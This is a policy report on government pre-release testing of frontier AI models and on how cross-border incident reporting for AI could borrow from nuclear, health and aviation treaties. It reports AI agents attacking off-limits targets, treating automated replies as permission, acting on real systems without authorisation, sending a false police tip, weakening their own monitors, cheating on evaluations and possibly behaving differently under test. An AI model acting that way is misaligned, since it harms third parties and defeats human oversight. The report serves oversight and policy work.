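The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) announced its first agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI, in August 2024. It has since renegotiated them to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk, a government technology news site. In May 2026 it added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on advanced models that were still unreleased, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*.

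Developers frequently give CAISI versions of their models with reduced safeguards or none. Evaluators from other parts of the US government can take part, and the agreements allow testing in classified environments. Classified testing lets evaluators use secret information about threats, but other governments would find it hard to check the results.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) also depends on developers' consent. In late 2024 it and its American counterpart jointly tested OpenAI's o1 and an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before release. AISI later examined an unreleased version of Claude Opus 4.5 for misaligned behaviour. By July 2026 it was attacking the internal monitors that companies use to watch their own models, which requires more cooperation than sending questions to a model.

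Much of this work happens late. In early September 2026, a British government spokesperson said AISI had tested GPT-6 Astra only the week before, according to IT Pro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. OpenAI had been using Astra internally before releasing it on 3 September.

NIST did not announce how long CAISI's testers get with each model. This matters because AISI has found that agents achieve more when they can use more computation. In one later AISI test, Astra took a median of 42.6 hours to complete the task, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026). Testers can run many attempts at once, but they also need time to study the results, change the test and try again.

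NIST did not say who decides on publication either. AISI publishes its own findings, though developers may publish them first. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* describes how OpenAI included AISI's results in the Astra system card, the safety document for the launch. AISI published its own post 25 days later.

Examiners need no agreement to test a model whose weights are public. In July 2026 AISI and CAISI jointly tested Kimi K3, an open Chinese model, and found that it trailed the leading closed American models in cyber ability. In a separate study, AISI found that two other open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Foreign examiners can learn a good deal from such tests about Chinese models after release, but nothing about models that Chinese laboratories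 are still training.

### What AISI found in GPT-6 Astra

Before Astra's release, AISI ran the model through a simulated security test that restricted which targets it was permitted to attack. The testers switched off its cyber classifiers, the programs that normally block harmful cyber activity. Astra completed a supply-chain attack (tampering with software that others rely on) against off-limits targets in 29.2 per cent of runs, compared with 6.3 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol and none for GPT-5.5, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026).

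AISI then rewrote the instructions to state that only the listed, local parts of the environment were in scope. Astra still occasionally completed an attack on a simulated internet target, so unclear instructions cannot explain all the behaviour.

In AISI's test, Astra often asked for permission before attacking, which the older models never did. It got an automated reply to use its best judgement, and sometimes took this as approval, even when it noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. Asking for permission might make the model safer if a person were there to refuse.

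AISI's main reservation was that Astra may have noticed signs of a simulation and behaved differently. A model that thinks its targets are imaginary might attack them more readily, in which case the 29.2 per cent figure would overstate the danger. AISI still thought Astra might attempt such attacks outside a simulation, citing the transcripts and earlier incidents.

OpenAI's own tests gave a more favourable picture. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reported that Astra was better than Sol at staying within its authorised scope. In a simulation of 54,218 internal coding tasks, Astra received 34 flags for more serious misbehaviour and Sol 73, according to Socket. Both sets of results may be right, because coding and trying to break into a network create different incentives to misbehave. But anyone who saw only the coding results would have thought Astra the safer model in general. This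 is a strong argument for having outsiders design some of the tests.

Outside testers can also cause harm. In July 2026, AISI ran a hacking exercise 122 times across seven models. In ten of those runs, an agent took unauthorised action on the live internet against real people and organisations, according to Civil Service World's *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing*. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took most of these actions, and Sol took the rest.

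AISI had given the agents internet access so that they could download tools and work more like human attackers. OpenAI later explained that AISI had named the networks the agents could attack and several they could not, but had not told them explicitly how they could use the open internet. The Record reported that AISI acknowledged its design choices had "to some degree" enabled the incident. On 1 October AISI described changes to its security and the work still to do. An international body would need similar precautions before it accepted a model with its safeguards off, and a host state could reasonably ask to see them.

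### What the European Commission can demand

Under Article 91 of the EU's AI Act, the Commission can require the developer of a general-purpose model to provide its technical documentation and any other information needed to check compliance. Article 92 lets the Commission's AI Office evaluate the model if that information is not enough. The office can also evaluate a model to investigate systemic risks, particularly after an alert from the Act's panel of independent scientific experts.

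The Commission can appoint outside experts for an evaluation. It can request access through an API or other technical means, and can ask for source code. A developer that refuses risks a fine of up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Neither AISI nor CAISI has comparable powers under its voluntary agreements.

The Commission has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026. It does not have to announce each request, and confidentiality rules cover what it receives, so the public may learn little about how often it uses its enforcement powers.

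The Act generally exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, which limits how far it covers training runs. The Commission expects developers of the riskiest models to manage risks from the start of training, but it is debatable whether it has the right to run its own tests at that stage. A developer can also keep a model out of Europe altogether. Techzine's *Claude Fable 5 en Mythos 5 geblokkeerd* observes that Europe has often received the most advanced AI late, or not at all, since the EU began regulating it.

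The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, got access to Mythos 5 only after a three-month delay, according to Tweakers' *Europese cyberwaakhond kan Mythos 5 na maanden vertraging testen*. Anthropic and the US government had both restricted who could use the model. ENISA does not have the AI Office's powers, so the delay did not test Article 92. But it suggests that if the Commission demanded access to a model that the US government wanted to keep in the country, the developer could have to choose between an EU fine and a dispute with its own government.

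### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026 Anthropic pledged to let outside evaluators work inside the company, and OpenAI promised to do the same. Such evaluators could follow a training run as it happens, which they cannot do when they only test a model briefly before release.

Evaluators would need more than a place in the company's building. Someone would also have to decide which meetings and records they could see, whether the company could dismiss them, and whether they could warn a government without the company's permission. If the company alone made these decisions, it could reverse them without anyone else's agreement.

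Developers already choose private firms to test their models. One firm, Irregular, tested GPT-6 Astra on attacks against current commercial software and hardware. In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, Irregular thanked OpenAI for a commitment to testing that was "reflected in the depth of evaluation we were able to conduct". A firm that wants to test the next model has a reason to stay on good terms with the developer, though the thanks may be deserved. Embedded evaluators would have the same problem unless someone other than the developer appointed and paid them.

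Nationality could be another obstacle. Without an exemption, another order like the US directive of June 2026 would exclude a foreign evaluator, even one already working at the company's offices.

### Can two countries get the same result?

The institutes have a forum for comparing their methods, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. It began in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. The founding members were Australia, Canada, the European Commission, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States; China was not among them.

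For the network's first joint exercise, the British, American and Singaporean institutes tested Llama 3.1, an open model from Meta. They found that small differences in method, and in how the model had been optimised to run, could change the results.

Another exercise, in July 2025, tested agents for risks including leaking sensitive information, committing fraud and carrying out cyberattacks. Agents are harder to compare than chatbots because an early choice affects their later steps. Two runs on the same computer can end differently, so testers need to repeat each task and report the spread of results.

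The institutes would also have to agree on how to score cheating, which made a large difference to METR's figures for Sol. In July 2026 AISI reported cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. The members continued to discuss best practice at a meeting in Seoul, and AISI's July account of the meeting still listed open questions about measurement.

Agreement on methods would make it easier for countries to trust each other's results, but it would not give them access to models. The institutes could each test a copy of Llama because its weights were public. To repeat the exercise on an unreleased American model, they would need the developer's consent and, in practice, the US government's.

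### How Washington held up British testing

On 1 September 2026 Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1, a model with relaxed safeguards, for approved partners only. AISI had not been able to test it. This was the first time Anthropic had left the institute out of its pre-release evaluations, according to IT Pro, and British officials worried about a protectionist shift among American companies.

The likely reason is that, as Politico reported on 24 September, the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with AISI until the US government had tested them (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, and a British official confirmed the report the next day. Anthropic declined to comment but had said at the launch that it was coordinating with the US government to widen access.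 According to Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, Anthropic had twice within a month not submitted a model to AISI.

A senior US official said the government wanted to make sure American systems were secure before companies shared the models with partners. The official also said this was American policy for every new frontier model, "because they're American companies". That second claim is hard to reconcile with AISI's earlier access unless American testers had always gone first. The security argument is more persuasive, because a model that can find unknown flaws in software can also be used to attack anyone who has not yet fixed them, and a government may want a few weeks to fix them first.

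On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the White House had reversed the request, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests* reported that Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, had lobbied for the change. He confirmed the next day that AISI would keep its access to the most powerful models before release. When a reporter asked how long the arrangement would last, he replied that a country relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome", according to NDTV Profit.

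AISI soon received a pre-release version of another OpenAI model, GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI said in TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*. AISI had spent five months building a simulated company network that it expected no model released in 2026 to break into. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts, the fastest in 5 hours and 18 minutes, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*.

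The result does not mean that the model can break into any well-defended company. Help Net Security explained that AISI had switched off the model's safeguards, the network had no human defenders, and a configuration mistake gave the model a better starting position than AISI intended. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre still responded to the result by telling organisations to revisit their risk assessments. Without special access, AISI could have tested only the public version, whose safeguards would have hidden much of this ability.

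The US government had disrupted this work without passing a law or, as far as the reports show, issuing an order. Britain is a close ally with a well-funded institute and ministers who could raise the matter with the White House. An international body would have less influence over the US government, and its staff might include citizens of countries that the United States regards as rivals. Agreements with laboratories alone would leave the body exposed to the same kind of request, so it would also need a commitment from the host state to let examinations go ahead.

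That commitment could still allow for the American concern about security. The host's own institute might test a model first, for a fixed number of days, while the government repaired the most serious weaknesses. The international examiners would then get the same version with the same safeguards turned off. To extend the delay, the host would have to ask and give its reasons in writing.

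## How are nuclear, health and aviation emergencies reported across borders?

A 1986 treaty requires governments to warn one another about nuclear accidents that may spread radiation abroad. The International Health Regulations of the World Health Organization (WHO) require the same for outbreaks that may spread internationally, and Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention on civil aviation does so for serious accidents to foreign aircraft. None of the three sets a penalty for failing to report, but hiding an emergency is hard because people abroad may detect the radiation, read about the outbreak or notice that an aircraft has not arrived.

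| | Nuclear accident | Disease outbreak | Air accident |
|---|---|---|---|
| What triggers a report | A release that may cross a border and affect another country's radiation safety | An event that meets two of four criteria, or one of a few listed diseases | A death, serious injury, major damage, a missing aircraft or a narrow escape |
| Who reports | The state responsible for the site | The state where the event occurs | Usually the state where it happens |
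| To whom | Affected states and the IAEA | WHO | The states of registration, operator, design and manufacture, and usually the UN's aviation agency |
| How fast | "Forthwith" | Within 24 hours of assessment | "With a minimum of delay" |
| Who may check | Affected states may ask questions | WHO may demand answers but needs consent to visit | Other states may join the investigation |
| What becomes public | Nothing has to | WHO usually keeps notifications confidential at first | The final report, within a year if possible |
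| If the state stays silent | A slow legal dispute, which states can opt out of | WHO can use other sources and warn other states | No penalty, but the airline's home state will probably know |

### Nuclear accidents

The reactor at Chernobyl exploded early on 26 April 1986. The Soviet government told other countries nothing until the evening of 28 April. By then, a worker's contaminated shoes had set off radiation alarms at the Forsmark nuclear plant in Sweden, more than 1,000 km away, and Swedish officials had asked Moscow for an explanation. Governments adopted the IAEA's *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* (1986) that September, and it entered into force on 27 October.

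The *1986 Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* (Centre for International Law, 1986) covers reactors, fuel plants, waste sites, transport and several uses of radioactive materials. It does not list nuclear weapons, though states may voluntarily report accidents it does not cover. A state must notify others if radioactive material escapes, or probably will, and may cross a border in amounts that could matter for another country's radiation safety. The state that had the accident judges whether these conditions are met.

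In 2017, monitoring stations across Europe detected ruthenium-106, and the readings pointed to the southern Urals, where Russia has its Mayak reprocessing plant. Russia denied that the plant was the source, and no country reported an accident. The levels in Europe were too low to harm health, so even a government that knew the source could have argued that it had no duty to report the release.

The state must first report what happened, when and where. It must then send whatever it knows about the cause, the size of the release, the weather and the protective measures it is taking, with updates until the emergency ends. The IAEA forwards the notification to its members and any other state the release may affect. Every party must keep a contact point that others can reach at any time.

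An affected country may ask for more information, and the notifying state must reply promptly "as far as is reasonably practicable". The treaty gives no one the right to inspect the damaged plant. If two states cannot settle a dispute about their obligations within a year, either can take it to arbitration or the International Court of Justice, unless one of them opted out when it joined. This process is too slow to get people the information they need during an emergency, such as whether milk is safe to drink.

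The seven-level International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale (INES) is used to tell the public how serious an event is. Levels 1 to 3 are incidents and levels 4 to 7 are accidents, and each level is roughly ten times as severe as the one below. The country where the event happened chooses the rating and can revise it. Japan rated the Fukushima accident of March 2011 at 4, then at 5, and a month after the accident at 7, the same as Chernobyl. An early rating can be far too low, but this does not affect the duty to notify, which does not depend on the rating.

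Regulators also share lessons from less serious events through the International Reporting System for Operating Experience, which the IAEA runs with the OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency. A report might explain why a valve failed and which other reactors could have the same fault. Reports usually arrive long after the event because the cause takes time to find. Only participants can read the full reports, so regulators can be frank about mistakes. The two agencies publish summaries of the main lessons.

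### Disease outbreaks

The International Health Regulations apply to almost every country. WHO must be able to reach each country's designated office, its national focal point, at any hour. When local doctors report something worrying, national officials assess it with a decision instrument in Annex 2 to the regulations, which asks four questions:

- Is the effect on public health serious?
- Is the event unusual or unexpected?
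- Is there a significant risk of international spread?
- Is there a significant risk of restrictions on travel or trade?

A country must notify WHO if the answer to at least two of these questions is yes. The Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness & Response's *COVID-19* (2021) explains that smallpox, polio, SARS and new subtypes of influenza must always be reported. Officials have 48 hours to assess an urgent event and another 24 hours to report it, so a country can follow the rules and still notify WHO three days after its national authorities first hear of an outbreak.

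Under the fourth question, a government that expects others to close their borders has an extra reason to report, but it also has a strong economic reason to avoid answering.

WHO can start inquiries without waiting for a government. The text in WHO's *Notification to States Parties of amendments to the International Health Regulations (2005)* (2024) allows it to use news stories, scientists' messages and other unofficial reports, but it must try to verify them with the country concerned before acting. The country has 24 hours to reply and provide any information it has. Other governments must also tell WHO, within 24 hours where practicable, if they find evidence of a risk abroad, such as an infected traveller.

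The regulations give WHO more freedom to share an unofficial report than an official one. It generally cannot share a government's notification with other countries until, for example, it has declared an emergency or confirmed that the disease is spreading internationally. This protects a government that reports early but leaves its neighbours less informed. But no government can veto an emergency declaration. If WHO and the affected country cannot agree within 48 hours, an expert committee considers the matter and WHO's director-general makes the final decision.

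Amendments that took effect for most countries on 19 September 2025 strengthened some of these rules. Governments now "should", rather than "may", keep WHO informed about events they know too little about to assess. If a country turns down WHO's help and the risk is large enough, WHO now "should", rather than "may", share what it knows with other countries. The amendments also created a higher level of alarm, the "pandemic emergency". They did not give WHO a right to send a team without the country's consent. The United States rejected the amendments in July 2025.

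### The first weeks of COVID-19

On 30 December 2019, Wuhan's health commission sent hospitals two urgent notices about pneumonia of unknown cause. The Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness & Response, which examined the international response to COVID-19, identified three ways WHO learned of the outbreak the next day, none of which was a notification from China's national focal point. Taiwan's disease control agency wrote to WHO to ask about news reports it had seen. ProMED, a website that collects disease alerts, published a machine translation of a Chinese business news story, and surveillance software picked it up. WHO's office in China also noticed a public bulletin from Wuhan.

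WHO formally asked China for more information on 1 January, and on 3 January it requested verification under the regulations. Chinese officials briefed it that day on 44 cases, and WHO alerted all governments two days later. More complete information came slowly. The Wuhan Institute of Virology sequenced almost the whole genome of the virus on 2 January, but no sequence was public until 11 January, when one from a Shanghai laboratory was released. WHO received a fuller list of cases on 16 January. Its first mission reached Wuhan on 20 January, the day Chinese experts confirmed on television that people were infecting one another.

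WHO's emergency committee met on 22 and 23 January and could not agree on whether to recommend declaring an international emergency. The director-general declared one on 30 January, when there were 98 cases in 18 countries outside China. WHO had learned of the outbreak one day after the hospital notices, and its formal procedure took another 30 days to reach the highest level of alert.

The Independent Panel thought that the outbreak had probably met the criteria for an emergency by 22 January. It described the formal notification and declaration procedures as "much too slow". It called the regulations "a conservative instrument" that held back rapid action, and criticised their step-by-step rules on confidentiality and verification. It also thought WHO could have told governments to assume that the virus was spreading between people until the evidence showed otherwise.

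A separate committee that reviewed the regulations for WHO was less critical of the rules and found more fault with how governments had applied them. Its chair told member states in November 2020 that it needed to understand why some countries were reluctant to report early and whether they needed incentives (WHO, 2020). The two diagnoses are compatible. China's government controlled most of the information that WHO needed in January, and a faster WHO procedure would not have made it share sooner. But faster rules could have shortened the eight days between the Emergency Committee's first meeting and the declaration.

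Governments were also slow to act on the warning. The Independent Panel called February 2020 "a lost month" because most countries waited to see how serious the disease would be. By 11 March, WHO had reports of 118,000 cases in 114 countries.

### Air accidents

*Annex 13* (2010), from the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency, defines an accident as an event in which the operation of an aircraft kills or seriously injures someone, or the aircraft suffers major damage or goes missing. It also covers serious incidents, which differ from accidents "only in the result" because an accident was highly probable but did not happen.

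Suppose a French-built airliner, registered in Ireland and operated by a Turkish airline, crashes in Kenya. Kenya must notify Ireland, Turkey, France and ICAO by the quickest means available, without waiting for missing details. It also leads the investigation, unless it delegates the work to another country or a regional body. If the airliner had crashed in the open ocean, Ireland would lead.

Ireland, Turkey and France may each appoint a representative, with technical advisers, to take part in the investigation. If many Canadians were on board, Canada could send an expert to visit the site, see the facts that Kenya released and receive the final report. According to ICAO's *What are the accident investigation provisions in Annex 13*, the agency normally takes part only if the states in charge ask for help, although it audits how well countries regulate aviation.

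Kenya's investigators must be independent and have unhampered access to the wreckage and flight recorders. They must send ICAO a preliminary report within 30 days, which Kenya can keep confidential. The final report should be public within 12 months if possible. If it is late, Kenya must publish a progress statement on each anniversary of the accident, according to ICAO's *Frequently Asked Questions*. IATA's *ICAO Annex 13 at a Glance* (2026), a guide from the airlines' trade association, gives the same timetable and adds that the draft report goes out for consultation before publication.

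Foreign participation makes a cover-up difficult, because the aircraft's manufacturer has design data that the investigating state lacks, and the airline has its own records. This safeguard is weaker when the investigating state caused the accident. Iran's armed forces shot down a Ukrainian airliner near Tehran in January 2020, and Iran denied it for three days. Iran still led the investigation because the aircraft had crashed there. Canada, which had lost dozens of citizens, complained that the final report did not explain why Iranian forces had fired.

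Under Annex 13 the sole purpose of an investigation is to prevent future accidents, and investigators must keep it separate from any proceedings to assign blame or liability. Prosecutors may still bring a case, but they have to run their own inquiry. A pilot who made a mistake therefore has less reason to hide it from accident investigators.

### Why protected reporting produces more reports

A crash is hard to hide, but often only the crew or an air traffic controller knows about a near miss. Bobbie Allen, a senior US aviation safety official, complained in 1966 that the industry was ignoring near misses even though it had "a live crew and an intact aircraft to tell the story". Crew members and controllers who report one may lose their jobs or face prosecution, while the benefit goes mostly to passengers on other flights.

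*Procedural justice for all*, an article on European civil aviation, warns that trust suffers when the authorities use safety reports to hold staff legally accountable. It mentions an aircraft maintenance engineer's eight-year legal battle over such accountability, and a single case like that can discourage many colleagues from reporting.

In 1997 a freedom of information law forced Denmark's aviation regulator to reveal the contents of incident reports. Airlines and other operators protested, and accident investigators stopped giving the regulator additional information. The number of reports in 1998 was half the 1996 number, according to Denmark's Civil Aviation Administration (2007).

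Denmark's parliament changed the law in 2001. Reporting was compulsory under the new system, but the authorities could not prosecute people on the basis of their own reports. According to SKYbrary's *Flight Safety Reporting in Denmark*, breaching a report's confidentiality became an offence. After two years, Danish officials told ICAO that the results showed "a clear improvement in reporting".

The drop in reports after 1997 is better evidence than the later improvement, because the 2001 law introduced compulsory reporting, immunity and confidentiality together, and any of them could have increased reporting. Even so, the evidence for the drop is only two annual totals from one small country. A change in air traffic could hardly explain reports halving in two years, but the publicity may have frightened staff more than disclosure alone would have.

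Weaker evidence from Europe supports the same conclusion. FlightGlobal reported that an independent study found European air traffic management had become safer in every respect except the rate of incident reporting and data sharing. A deputy director of Eurocontrol, which coordinates air traffic management in Europe, said this was because most European states lacked legal protection for people who report incidents. That was an official's explanation, not a finding from comparing states with and without such protection.

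Surveys of pilots come closer to such a comparison. Among 539 pilots based in Europe, where the law now protects people who report honest mistakes, 33 per cent admitted failing to report safety information or reporting less than they should have. In an earlier survey of pilots based in Australia, 53 per cent did. Airlines, training and attitudes also differ between Europe and Australia, and pilots may not answer truthfully about breaking the rules. Legal protection does not solve the whole problem, since a third of the European pilots still withheld something.

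People can also mistake a rise in reports for a rise in accidents. If an airline receives twice as many reports after it promises confidentiality, its flights have probably not become twice as dangerous. Regulators who judge airlines by the number of reports would give them a reason to discourage reporting.

### What makes a government report promptly?

There is much less evidence about reporting by governments than by pilots, and most of the evidence on governments comes from individual emergencies. No one has tested two notification treaties side by side.

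Independent detection has the best record. Swedish monitors exposed Chernobyl before the Soviet government announced it, and news reports led WHO to the outbreak in Wuhan. SARS, which predates the current health regulations, is a rough comparison. Its first known cases appeared in China in November 2002, but WHO received an official report only in February 2003. WHO knew about the Wuhan outbreak in the same month as the first known cases. Its right to use unofficial reports probably helped, but so did the growth of the internet and better surveillance software. Independent detection works best for hazards that leave traces abroad, which a dangerous AI model inside a laboratory might not.

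A right to ask questions that must be answered by a short deadline also seems useful. WHO first asked China for more information, then requested verification under the regulations two days later, and China briefed WHO that same day. One quick response is weak evidence, particularly as the briefing left out much of what WHO needed.

The case for sending an incomplete warning immediately rests mainly on common sense, because there are no measurements in these examples of how many hours it saves. Annex 13 requires the first message even if details are missing. The health regulations start their 24-hour deadline only after officials have assessed the event, so a government that wants more time can prolong the assessment. Separate channels for urgent warnings and detailed lessons, like those in the nuclear system, also let officials send a warning before they understand the cause.

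Protection for those who report is the hardest feature to extend from people to governments. Denmark could promise pilots that prosecutors would not use their reports, because its parliament controls Danish law, but WHO cannot promise a country that others will keep buying its goods or accepting its travellers. When South Africa promptly reported the Omicron variant of COVID-19 in November 2021, Britain and other countries began restricting flights from southern Africa within about two days.

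## What would a rule for reporting AI incidents between countries have to say?

California and the European Union already require AI developers to report serious incidents, and New York will do so from January 2027. In October 2026 a White House task force told American developers that they must report incidents too. All these reports go from a company to a government. If that government learns that an AI agent has broken into computers abroad, these rules do not require it to warn the affected country.

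A rule between countries would have to create a duty to report AI incidents and specify which events count, when the deadline starts, who may read the report and who may investigate.

### What developers have to report now

| Rule | What triggers a report | Deadline | Who receives it | What becomes public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and its Code of Practice | Death, serious harm, major disruption of critical infrastructure or a breach of fundamental rights; the code adds serious cybersecurity breaches | "Without undue delay" in the Act, 2 to 15 days in the code | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Nothing has to |
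| California's SB 53 | Death or injury from loss of control or stolen weights, harm on a catastrophic scale, or some kinds of deception by a model | 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours if someone may soon die or suffer serious injury | The state's Office of Emergency Services, or another suitable authority in urgent cases | An anonymised yearly summary |
| New York's RAISE Act | Serious safety incidents, defined much as in California | 72 hours after the developer determines that one has occurred | The state government | A yearly state report |
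| US task force statement | "Incidents involving their models", with no definition | "Immediately" | The government and the organisations affected | Full transparency, in the case that prompted the statement |

The EU's code gives developers two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death and 15 for other serious harm. The countdown starts when the developer learns that its model was involved. Signing the code is voluntary, but the AI Act itself requires every developer whose general-purpose model poses systemic risk to report incidents.

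California's SB 53 requires developers to report loss of control only if it kills or injures someone, and property damage only on a catastrophic scale, which starts at $1 billion. An AI agent could therefore read a foreign government's files without triggering a report, unless the model had also deceived its developer in a way that made a catastrophe materially more likely. Jones Day's *California Enacts SB 53, Setting New Standards For Frontier AI Safety Disclosures* (2025) describes the trigger more broadly, as incidents relating to death, injury, property damage or loss of control.

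The task force statement sounds stricter than any of these laws, but it cites no statute and sets no penalty or deadline in hours. On 9 October, Anthropic confirmed that models it was testing had taken unintended actions on outside systems. One had submitted 20 visa applications through the State Department's public website. The White House's AI task force, called the Super Intelligence Force, responded that reporting was "not optional" and called it "a critical national security obligation". *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026) includes the full statement.

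Eight days later the task force was still only considering mandatory reporting, according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026). Gold reported in *White House's AI task force gets to work* (2026) that the task force adopted its charter on 15 October and has 120 days to answer questions about government oversight. Its recommendations are therefore due in February 2027. On 3 December, officials met the companies that had signed a voluntary White House accord. The dates they announced (CNA, *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, 2026) concern auditors, board committees and internal controls, not incident reports.

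The statement therefore looks like a political demand rather than a legal duty. Companies may obey it anyway, since the administration can pressure them in other ways. By contrast, the Commerce Department relied on the Defense Production Act of 1950 when it began collecting safety test results from developers in January 2024, according to Axios' *Commerce Department starts requiring AI model operators to report key security data* (2024). President Trump revoked the executive order behind that requirement a year later.

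A bill proposed in June 2026 could supply the missing statute. Gladewater Mirror's *Moran introduces AI Incident Reporting Act to keep tabs on artificial intelligence* says the bill would give developers seven days to report dangerous activity to the Commerce Department, which would then have 48 hours to notify congressional leaders of the most serious cases. As described, the bill would not require anyone to notify other governments.

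The EU comes closest to requiring governments to report AI incidents to each other. Under NIS2, its main cybersecurity directive, a member state must, where appropriate, inform other affected members about a significant cyber incident, whatever caused it. The directive would cover an AI agent that disrupted hospitals in France and Belgium, but it gives no rights to countries outside the EU, such as Australia or Kenya. In September 2026, the United States and China announced an incident channel that covers only the two of them.

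The OECD's common reporting framework, published in 2025, has 29 criteria for describing an AI incident, such as the harm, the people affected and the system involved. Two countries that used it could compare their records. However, it does not require anyone to report, and it sets no deadline, designates no office to receive urgent warnings and gives nobody the right to check a report.

The OECD's separate incident database recorded a rise of almost 50 per cent between April and October 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support*. The database relies heavily on news coverage, so some of the rise may reflect greater press interest. It will also miss any incident that the company and its victim both keep secret.

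### When should the deadline start?

If a treaty had given developers 24 hours to report, as the health regulations give governments, the result would have depended on whether the 24 hours began when the event occurred or when the developer discovered it. Three incidents from 2026 show the difference.

| | Hugging Face | Australia's Medicare statistics portal | Philadelphia police |
|---|---|---|---|
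| Event | OpenAI agents attacked the company on 11–13 July | An OpenAI agent opened non-public files on 18 June | An Anthropic model sent a false homicide tip on 18 July |
| Developer knew | 20 July | August | About 28 September |
| Developer gave notice | 21 July, publicly | 10 September | Early October |
| Due 24 hours after the event began | 12 July | 19 June | 19 July |
| Due 24 hours after the developer knew | 21 July | Between 2 August and 1 September | 29 September |

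A deadline that starts with the event is easy to calculate but impossible to meet if the developer has not noticed anything. OpenAI would have broken the rule on 19 June without knowing there was anything to report. Lawmakers might accept that to punish developers for poor monitoring. But a company that discovers an incident after the deadline has less reason to report it quickly and some reason not to report it at all.

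Counting the reporting deadline from discovery is fairer, but it lets a developer that detects incidents late comply even if victims don't know for months. The Philadelphia tip went undetected for 72 days, according to TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*. Anthropic could have waited until 29 September to warn the police and still met a 24-hour rule counted from discovery.

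OpenAI told Australia about the incident 84 days after it happened. A rule requiring notice within 24 hours of discovery would have brought the warning forward by between nine and 39 days, but it would still have come at least 45 days after the incident. Biometric Update reported that an Australian government review later found the agent had not accessed sensitive personal data, but nobody could have known that in advance.

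A reporting rule triggered by discovery would have changed nothing in the Hugging Face case. The company disclosed the attack itself on 16 July. OpenAI traced it to its own agents on 20 July and announced this the next day, according to a news report on Rep. Lieu's website. Hugging Face then learned who was responsible, but the attack had been over for more than a week.

A treaty could keep the fairer starting point and also require developers to look for incidents, perhaps by searching their agents' records every 30 days for contact with outside systems and signing a statement of what they found. If the search worked, an incident would be reported within about 31 days of happening. Reports should also give the dates of the event, its discovery and the notification, so that governments can see whether a company was slow to discover the event or to report it.

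The rule would have to require that records be kept long enough to cover incidents discovered late. Google took about four months to confirm a breach by its Gemini model in May, according to TechRadar, so six months seems a sensible minimum. The TechRadar article, written by an executive at a security company, also recommends relying on logs from the system an agent enters, because agents have weakened their own monitors.

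Even a 24-hour deadline is too long while an attack is still under way. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports that participants at a US government workshop warned that automated attacks and agent failures may develop faster than human responders can react. In such cases, the developer should send what it knows at once and correct it later.

### Which events should count?

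American agencies have made the most detailed attempt to define an AI incident. The voluntary *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), from NIST, NSA and CISA, describes a control incident as an agent taking significant uninstructed actions that break through the limits its operator set for the task or for human oversight. An incident can qualify even if it affects no one outside the company. A near miss creates a foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident without causing one.

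*The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) uses the visa applications to show why an ordinary definition of a cyber incident is too narrow. Anthropic had told the model to fill in a practice form. When the practice form failed to load, the model found the real one and submitted it. Nobody had hacked the model, and the State Department said no one had compromised its systems. The episode looks like a control incident under the American definition, but it almost certainly would not trigger a report under California's law.

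The American definition is less suitable for urgent warnings between countries because it excludes actions directed by an attacker. If someone plants hidden instructions on a web page and an agent follows them into a hospital's computers, the hospital needs the same warning as if the agent had acted on its own. On the first day, the developer may not know which happened. The rule should therefore require a warning when an agent has entered, altered or disrupted a system in another country without permission, or may be about to, whether or not an attacker directed it. Countries could keep their own definitions for domestic reports.

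The rule should also cover unreleased models. One took part in the attack on Hugging Face alongside GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Hindustan Times' *UN panel raises questions about the way AI models are currently trained*.

Near misses belong in a slower system for learning lessons, because a duty to report every one abroad within a day would make urgent warnings hard to spot. Records of near misses can show which safeguard keeps failing before a failure causes serious harm. Hoefer notes that GovAI, a research organisation, has recommended collecting them. Britain's government said on 12 October that it would look at how to identify and report them, according to HSF Kramer's *Cyber Monthly Wrap-up (UK, EMEA And The US)* (2026).

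The number of serious cases should be manageable. Four laboratories disclosed about 30 accounts of unauthorised agent actions between July and October. TechRadar estimates that the true number is more than 80 and that about half of such actions reached an outside party. A rule covering that half would produce roughly 15 to 40 warnings in four months, or fewer if it covered only those that crossed a border. Better monitoring would probably raise the number.

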